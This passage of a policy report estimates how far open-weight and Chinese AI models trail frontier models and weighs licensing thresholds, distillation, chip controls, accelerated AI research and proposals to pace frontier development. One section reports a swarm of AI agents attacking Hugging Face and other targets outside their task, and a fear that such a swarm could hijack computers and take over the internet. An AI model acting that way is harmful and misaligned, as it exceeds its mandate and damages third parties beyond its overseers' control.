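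Some lag would always remain, because the stronger model has to exist before anyone can copy it. Its length would depend on how quickly a developer could collect the model's outputs and train on them. Copying may work less well for frontier models, which are much more complex than DistilBERT. But the best open-weight model trailed closed models by only six to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026, so a year may be too long an estimate for some skills.

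If someone steals a licensed model, the lag disappears. Stealing only the leaders' newest methods reduces D from half a year to zero, which shortens the lag under a one-tenth threshold from 12 months to about 9. The lag also disappears if a licensed company publishes its model's parameters, because, as Pilz and colleagues point out, the model's capabilities then spread immediately. To preserve any lag, a licensing scheme therefore has to restrict the open release of licensed models as well as require companies to protect them from theft.

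Reinforcement learning could change the lag in either direction. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and improved them only through later training. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency miss such gains, and Epoch AI says there is too little public data for a reliable trend. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. At 24-fold growth a year, that equals 6 to 11 months of progress.

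If exempt developers can get the same improvement cheaply, for instance by training an open-weight model further, the lag does not grow. If the improvement requires expensive training environments that only the leaders have, the lag could be most of a year longer than the formula gives.

Many exempt developers will also train well below the threshold. A run at one tenth of Grok 4's compute would cost about $40 million at CNAS's projected prices for 2026, and most small firms cannot spend that much on one model. A developer that uses only a tenth of the compute it is allowed falls almost nine months further behind. In the invented example, the rule permits a lag of 12 months, but the strongest exempt developer is 19 months behind because it has too little compute to get closer.

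The formula also assumes that an exempt developer's methods are no better than those of the company with the largest training run. If the exempt developer's methods are ten times as efficient, a one-tenth threshold produces no lag.

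## Lags measured between leading and freely available models

No government licenses frontier models, so nobody can yet observe how far unlicensed developers would trail licensed ones, but researchers have measured several similar lags. In 2026, the best models that anyone could download were mostly four to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private and sell access. This lag is well under two years, and shorter than the one year that the formula gives for a threshold at one tenth of the leaders' compute.

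### Stand-ins for unlicensed models

Open-weight models are the closest thing to unlicensed ones, because people can run and modify them without permission and their developers have much less computing power than the leading developers. But under a rising threshold, an exempt developer would have to keep its models below the threshold, whereas Moonshot and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that publish leading open-weight models, face no such limit and can train the largest model their chips allow. An unlicensed developer could also keep its parameters private, so the best open-weight model is not necessarily the best model that would not need a licence.

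Chinese models are a close proxy for models from developers outside the reach of an American licensing law, since a US threshold would not bind Chinese companies. Licensing would affect them mainly because their rivals might have to guard their models and methods better. However, many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the lags of Chinese and open-weight models are not independent evidence.

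Models small enough for a home computer show what the people who are hardest to supervise could use. Whether a model runs at home depends on the graphics card's memory, not on how much compute went into training. A large company can spend heavily on training a small model, or distil one from its own best model, so some of these models might come from licensed developers.

### How to measure a lag

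The basic method is to pick a score and measure the time between a leading model first reaching it and a follower doing so. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 150. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, while the company's previous model, from January, scored 148.2. The lag at a score of 150 was therefore a little over eight months.

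Measuring the lag at a single score is unreliable because the leaders advance in jumps. GPT-5's 150 was about the best score until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. If the target is Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6, the first closed model to reach it was Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag is only five months. Raising the target from 150 to 151.6 thus shortens the lag by more than three months, but the index cannot measure models that finely. Epoch's uncertainty range is 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5 and 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. Researchers therefore average over many scores or many dates.

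Epoch averaged the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by recalculating the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated the open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright.

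Six months is probably the better figure for thinking about licensing. The 5% rule resolves uncertainty in followers' favor, so noisier scores shorten the measured lag. The capability gap also supports the longer figure. Over the same period, the best closed model was ahead by an average of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the leaders need about seven months to gain 8 points.

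### The latest estimates

In October 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model for cyber tasks, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running series of measurements. In September the same series reported a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about 60 photos of IKEA furniture being assembled. Scores on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. The test is narrow, but unusual enough that few developers are likely to have trained for it.

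Two government institutes tested an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, soon after its release in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates the model about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks, it was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got a similar result for cyber tasks. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short tasks. On a simulated corporate network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI gives less weight to the simulated networks because it has only a few of them, and it puts the overall lag at four to seven months.

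These tests compared GLM-5.2 with models from before a large jump. In April 2026 two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest gains in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen, and the institute warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar gains. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The institutes did not convert these scores into a lag in months. A lag measured just before followers have to match a big jump can easily look shorter than one measured afterwards, which may partly explain why Epoch's October figure is at the upper end of UK AISI's range.

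The longest of the recent estimates comes from CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI used a method from the marking of exams, called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI converts ability to a scale on which every 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI dates DeepSeek's model by finding an older American model with similar ability, in this case GPT-5.

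Epoch AI found that Chinese models in general have lagged behind American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In an older report, from August 2025, it found that models small enough to run on a home computer with a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

| Published | Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
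| October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |
| September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture photos | Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, cyber tasks | UK AISI | 4–7 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall | CAISI | About 6 months |
| May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general index | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 if the follower must score higher |
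| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, overall | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Covers 2023 onwards | Chinese and American models, general index | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| August 2025 | Models for home computers and frontier models | Epoch AI | Up to a year |

It is hard to say whether the lag is growing or shrinking. On UK AISI's cyber tests, freely available models have caught up a little from the lag of six to ten months measured for models from most of 2025. On the general index, they have fallen slightly further behind than the average of three months and 7 points that Epoch AI reported in October 2025. Neither change is large compared with the uncertainty. The capability gap can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the best scores are rising faster than before, so each month of lag now represents more points.

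### Why the true lag is probably longer

Developers can train their models for well-known tests, and followers seem to do this more than leaders. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months older. CAISI put the lag at eight months, using tests it had chosen in advance, some of them private. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, so a mistake in running the model is unlikely to explain the longer lag it found.

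Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as somewhere between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding. On PortBench it scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

The same pattern appears in *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, which puts open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Its data have gaps because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. The analysts threw out a data point when they judged that an untested model had probably reached that score first.

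Training for the test may not explain all of this difference. Models already score above 90% on many public benchmarks, which leaves little room for the leaders to show that they are better. This also makes gaps given as percentages harder to interpret. Stanford's AI Index found a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, which Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes as near parity. The followers could take a few weeks or most of a year to close a 2.7% gap, depending on the test.

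Lag estimates also leave out models that the leading companies have not released. Epoch AI notes that these companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. If a company uses a model internally for four months before selling it, followers who match it six months after release are ten months behind. A licensing law that covers training would apply to the model before its release, so the longer figure is the relevant one. Open-weight developers tend to publish sooner because publishing their models is their aim. Moonshot, for example, planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters within 11 days of launching it.

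A few choices in the testing make the lag look longer than it is. UK AISI did not tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Somebody determined to get the most out of GLM-5.2 could probably do better. CAISI found that a prompt supplied by Z.ai raised the model's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%, though this is much smaller than the differences on private tests. Eight months seems a fairer estimate of the general lag than four, with perhaps a few months more for unreleased models.

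### What has kept followers close

Falling compute requirements explain much of why freely available models stay close to leading ones. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute.

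That is faster than the lag formula would predict. A developer with an eleventh of the leaders' compute should be about a year behind if its methods are half a year old, and nine months behind even with the latest methods. Moonshot's lag was closer to seven months, allowing a month or two for the missing points. Part of the difference may come from training for benchmarks, which would make Kimi K2.5 look better than it is. The rest suggests that Moonshot had help that the formula leaves out.

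#### Published methods and people

*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models' lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. R1 rivalled o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024 and fully released in December. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, but DeepSeek worked out its own and published it, so other companies could use it too. OpenAI's secrecy therefore held off a rival to o1 for only a few months, even counting from the preview.

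Pilz and colleagues noted that engineers also spread methods when they change jobs, but none of the lag estimates separates this effect from the effects of published papers or independent discovery.

#### Distillation

The most disputed cause is distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

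The simplest way for a company to use such exchanges is to train its own model on Claude's answers. It can also have Claude write thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, or have Claude grade its own model's attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is right, distillation lets a follower start learning from a frontier model almost as soon as it comes out.

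None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. The fullest account of the Chinese side is a Reuters investigation from November, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In July talks, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

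Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which leave little doubt that training on another model's answers is common. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. This appeals to developers because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

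It is less clear how much distillation shortens the lag. Anthropic sees what its customers ask but mostly not what they do with the answers, and it has a commercial interest in the matter and supports export controls. Its numbers also suggest that distillation doesn't explain everything. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, yet two months later it released the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested by then. DeepSeek may also have copied from other companies, or made better use of fewer answers. But distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, as Reuters notes, and a company still needs a good model of its own to train.

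The best available estimate of how much distillation narrows the gap comes from DeepSeek's researchers. In October 2026 they estimated that if distillation became impossible, the gap between the best American and Chinese models would grow to nine months, from about three to six. This implies that distillation shortens the gap by three to six months. Parekh (2026) reports the estimate in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, which summarises The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. This is a second-hand account of an informal guess, but DeepSeek's researchers know better than outsiders how much they rely on American models.

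### What could lengthen the lag

#### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for years, but Chinese companies found ways around the restrictions. They bought smuggled chips until a crackdown about a year ago, then mostly rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. Parekh reports that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power this way, and that the rented chips were vital for training Kimi K3.

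On 19 November 2026 the US government closed much of this route by requiring data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil to get a licence to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing data centres have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers can replace only part of the lost computing power, since Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI computing this year as Huawei's.

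The history of such forecasts is a reason for caution. In 2024 CNAS projected that developers cut off from better chips would fall two to three years behind. A CNAS report from 2026 puts China only three to 12 months behind, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). The projection assumed that the developers would never get chips better than those of 2020, but in practice they were renting recent ones, so the smaller gap does not quite refute it. If the new rule works, 2027 will be a better test. DeepSeek's researchers made their nine-month estimate before the government announced the rule, so the combined effect could be larger.

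Better enforcement may also matter less than it seems. Chinese companies can still lease chips through intermediaries or pay people to write training data, and Kimi K2.5 shows how much they can do with little compute. Anthropic argues that export controls and measures against distillation reinforce each other, because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips.

#### Secrecy

American companies' models have become harder to copy because Anthropic and OpenAI have policed distillation much more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say that text from the companies' newest models contains a kind of statistical fingerprint, and that suspicious accounts get weaker answers. Anthropic also shares information about suspected distillers with other AI companies and with cloud providers.

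A company can go further and keep its best models to itself so that nobody else can distil them. It would lose sales, and followers could still discover the same methods independently, as DeepSeek did with R1. The secret models would also be missing from public benchmarks, so the measurements might not show a growing lag.

#### Developers who stop publishing weights

The lag of open-weight models depends on what a handful of companies choose to publish. Meta built its reputation in AI on the open-weight Llama models, but it kept its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, closed. Epoch AI gives Muse Spark a score of 155.1, a level the closed frontier had reached two months earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. If Meta had published the weights, Muse Spark would have been the best open-weight model by more than three points, and the lag would have fallen to about two months.

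Alibaba also keeps some of its Qwen models closed. If more companies did the same, the measured lag of open-weight models would grow, even though the companies would be no less capable. A licensing scheme exempts models below the threshold whether or not people can download them, so an exempt company could sell access to a closed model that was well ahead of anything freely available. But the company could watch for misuse and withdraw the model, which it couldn't do if it had published the weights.

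### What a law would have to add to reach two years

None of these comparisons shows a lag of two years. The longest recorded lag is 14 months, for Chinese models at some point since 2023, and DeepSeek's researchers expect a lag of nine months even without distillation. A law would have to add 15 months to that nine-month lag to bring it to two years.

A licensing threshold at one tenth of the largest training run would not constrain the leading open-weight models. Grok 4 is the largest known run, which would put the threshold at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates that the leading open-weight models of late 2025 and January 2026 took only 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so their developers could use eight times as much compute without needing a licence. The threshold would begin to constrain them at about a hundredth of the largest run, and only if the law could be enforced against them, which is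 mostly not possible for companies in China.

The extra months would therefore have to come from duties on the licensed companies and from controls on chips. A licence could require a company to check who its customers are, look for signs of distillation and keep its parameters private. Ending distillation altogether would bring the lag to nine months, going by the estimate from DeepSeek. A licence could also require secrecy about training methods. Each extra year that methods stay secret adds about seven months to the lag, according to the formula. Ending distillation and keeping methods secret for one extra year would together bring the lag to 16 months if the effects simply add up, which is optimistic. Chip controls would have to supply the remaining eight months and hold in every country where a developer could rent a data centre.

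These duties also have drawbacks. UK AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for safety research that requires access to the model's parameters. If publishing licensed models were banned, researchers would have to do that research on models that trail the frontier by at least the length of the lag.

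## What a two-year gap amounts to when progress is steady, faster or slowed

At the late-2026 pace of progress, a model two years behind the leader can handle tasks only about a hundredth as long. This difference in task length would grow if AI sped up research inside the leading companies, and shrink if governments slowed those companies while everyone else carried on. In 2026, evidence of such a speed-up appeared, and a California senator introduced a bill to slow the leading companies.

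### From months to ability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

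If horizons double every d months and a follower is L months behind, the leader's horizon is 2^(L/d) times the follower's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a two-year lag is about 6.7 doublings, so the leader's horizon is roughly 100 times the follower's.

| Lag | Ratio of time horizons | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
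| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 1 year | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 2 years | 100 | 16 minutes |

Eight months is a fair estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. With that gap, the leading model can do jobs that would take a skilled person more than three working days, while the trailing model can do jobs that would take most of one day. A model two years behind can do only small tasks.

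The factor of 100 may be somewhat high. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. To reach 27 hours a little over 15 months later, the horizon would have to double every 4.3 months, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of about 50 in two years. METR used different sets of tasks for the two figures, so the comparison is rough.

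In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that stretches both horizons equally cancels out of the ratio between two models, but a 10% error in the doubling time would put the two-year ratio anywhere from about 70 to 170. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its hardest tasks to more skilled people, which could also change the doubling time.

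The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to ordinary work. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using freelance projects that clients had paid for. It gives the share of projects in which an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company one year behind the leader would therefore complete two or three projects in a hundred, compared with the leader's 41.

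A ratio of percentages cannot keep growing like this, because no score can exceed 100%. Odds are easier to compare. The best agent's odds of success rose 27-fold, from about 1:39 to 7:10. Another 27-fold rise would take the leader to a success rate of about 95%, and a company still a year behind would be at 41%. The follower would then complete almost half as many projects as the leader, up from a sixteenth now, even though the lag had not changed.

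### What the ratios leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can score. METR compares models with skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or new employee. Someone who already knows the code would be faster. Models do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, so a ratio for software may not hold elsewhere.

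On tasks that depend on judgment, leading models may have little advantage over models two years behind, because both can fail completely. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

Sources disagree about how fast AI's time horizon on real work is growing. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about how their own staff use AI. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that the trend implies are 33 times as long as OpenAI's data show and 41 times as long as Google's. If the trend exaggerated every horizon by the same factor, the exaggeration would cancel out of the ratio between two dates, like ErnestScribbler's errors. But Naam also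 finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implies. If so, the horizon would grow by a factor well below 100 in two years. The Remote Labor Index is evidence of faster growth, since it uses whole commercial projects and scores on it rose steeply.

Equal ratios between time horizons are not equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

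A hundredfold ratio also makes little difference on tasks that the older model already does well. Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves a model's odds of completing it. The next table compares a leader with a 27-hour horizon to a model two years behind with a 16-minute horizon.

| Time a skilled person needs | Leader's success rate | Success rate two years behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 94% |
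| 16 minutes | 99% | 50% |
| 2.7 hours | 91% | 9% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 1% |

Two years of progress add six percentage points to the success rate on the one-minute task and 82 points on the 2.7-hour task. Someone using the older model can narrow the gap further by trying again, if a success is easy to recognise. When each independent attempt has a 50% chance of success, at least one of three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time. Retrying helps less if the model cannot do some tasks at all. METR found that on tasks of around GPT-5's two-hour horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

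### If progress stays steady

If all developers keep doubling their models' horizons every 3.6 months, the leading model's horizon will stay 100 times as long as that of a model two years behind, but both models will be able to do longer tasks. After another year, the leader's horizon would be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, and the follower's would be 2.7 hours, slightly longer than GPT-5's.

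Under the earlier formula, a licensing threshold at one tenth of the leaders' compute gives a lag of about a year, and therefore a ratio of about 10. A ratio of 100 would require a two-year lag, and so a much lower threshold.

### If AI speeds up research inside the leading companies

Suppose that the leader starts two years ahead and then moves at double its old speed, while the follower keeps to the old pace.

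| | Ratio of time horizons | Time since the leader was at the follower's level | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 2 years | 2 years |
| After one year | 1,000 | 2 years | 3 years |
| After two years | 10,000 | 2 years | 4 years |

A regulator that compared the follower with the leader's past models would measure the same lag for the first two years, because the follower would still be matching models that the leader had built before it sped up. The measured lag would start to grow in the third year. By then, the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the follower's would have grown a hundredfold.

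#### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, gives evidence that one leading company has sped up by about this much. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from mid-August. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis.

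The team measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included models the company had not released. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) puts the current trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year, so the earlier pace must have been about 15. A developer two years behind would have trailed the leader by about 30 points at the earlier pace and would trail by 58 at the current one.

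METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

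The assessment has serious limits. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, and most of the evidence concerns well-specified tasks. Different analyses of the benchmarks put progress at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Because these differences compound, a leader that started two years ahead and moved at 1.4 times its old speed would have about 650 times the follower's horizon after two years, compared with 160 times at 1.1 times its old speed.

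Readers also cannot check METR's main reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If so, the redactions help to keep those developers behind.

Part of the acceleration may have been a single jump when Anthropic built its Mythos models. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier pace also fits well. A jump opens a gap of fixed size, which followers close once they work out how to match it. Faster growth opens a gap that widens every month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be explained by a jump, but that the unreleased ones rule out a jump with no faster growth afterwards. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement,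 in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

#### How much faster the researchers must be working

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two, because effective compute also depends on training compute, which has not accelerated. At the 24-fold yearly growth assumed earlier, two years' progress in one year would mean 24 × 24 = 576-fold growth. With training compute still growing fourfold, efficiency would have to grow 144-fold in that year instead of sixfold, which equals about 2.8 years of efficiency gains at the old rate. Cotra's own estimate is two to three times the old rate.

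Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra reckons that if labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so between 4 and 9. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her rough estimate to 10. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12.

The effect on exempt developers depends on whether they get the new methods. If the methods still reach them after half a year, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be nine months behind instead of twelve, because the leaders pass through each level so quickly. But the leaders would have 120 times as much effective compute as that developer, up from 24 times. If the methods stay secret, the exempt developer falls further behind each year, as in the table above.

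Exempt developers can buy access to released models and use them for their own research, so some of the speed-up would spread to them, but late and in smaller amounts. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies keep stronger models for internal use and says they run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

Nobody knows whether the acceleration will reinforce itself. Cotra notes that extrapolating it implies superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*, where he thinks the doubled pace disproves the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back, but that such a shortage could still appear later. Progress could also slow if the best new algorithms emerge only at ever larger scales of training. In either case, the gap facing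 exempt developers would still be large but would widen more slowly.

### If only the leaders slow down

The gap between two developers closes at the follower's speed minus the leader's. If the follower starts G months behind and moves at a fraction f of the normal pace, while the leader moves at a fraction s, the follower catches up after G / (f − s) months. With the leader at half speed and the follower at full speed, a follower one year behind catches up in 12 / (1 − 0.5) = 24 months.

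| Follower's speed, with the leader at half speed | Time to draw level from one year behind | Time to draw level from eight months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Three quarters | 4 years | 2 years 8 months |
| Three fifths | 10 years | 6 years 8 months |
| Half | Never | Never |

A small drop in the follower's speed therefore makes a large difference. In the second half of 2026, people inside and outside the leading companies proposed several ways to slow the leaders, besides limits on pretraining loss and the ceiling in the Rolling Thresholds plan.

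#### Amodei's two essays

In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to pace AI development. Anthropic's chief executive took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

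Amodei's plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the sort of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would then seek an understanding with authoritarian ones while keeping export controls on chips. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, because current models, unlike those of 2023, are capable enough that researchers can learn how alignment goes wrong by studying them.

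Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines possible legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace the frontier more generally. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

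#### Limits on research

The AI Futures Project published more detailed options in August. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest starting with the simplest and moving to harder ones as officials gain experience:

- The government temporarily stops companies from improving their most capable models, for instance by requiring them to spend all their computing power on serving customers.
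- Companies must spend a minimum share of computing power on customers, perhaps 70%, and another share on safety research that they publish, perhaps 25%.
- Companies may use AI for their own AI research only up to a certain level of capability, which could rise over time.
- Outside assessors enforce a maximum level of risk, such as less than 1% existential risk a month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit would run a risk of about 11% a year.

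The suggested limit on AI used in research would let companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This caps the capability of AI used for that purpose, and the cap rises automatically as models age. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has a sixth of the newest model's time horizon. If progress were twice as fast, it would have about a thirtieth. The rule therefore becomes stricter, relative to the newest models, when AI is accelerating research the most.

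In November, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) built on the idea of limiting computing power. Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, sort the jobs by whether they help to make models more capable, and publish the totals after an independent audit. The government or the companies could then reduce the share of computing power that goes to improving capabilities. In one example, this share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed computing power goes to customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping this share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

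Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves a company with about 4.3 times less computing power for this research. If its total computing power grows fourfold a year, the amount available for this research returns to its earlier level after just over 12 months. A fixed percentage cap therefore delays the leaders once, by about a year, and their research then grows at its old rate unless officials keep tightening the cap.

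### California's SB 27

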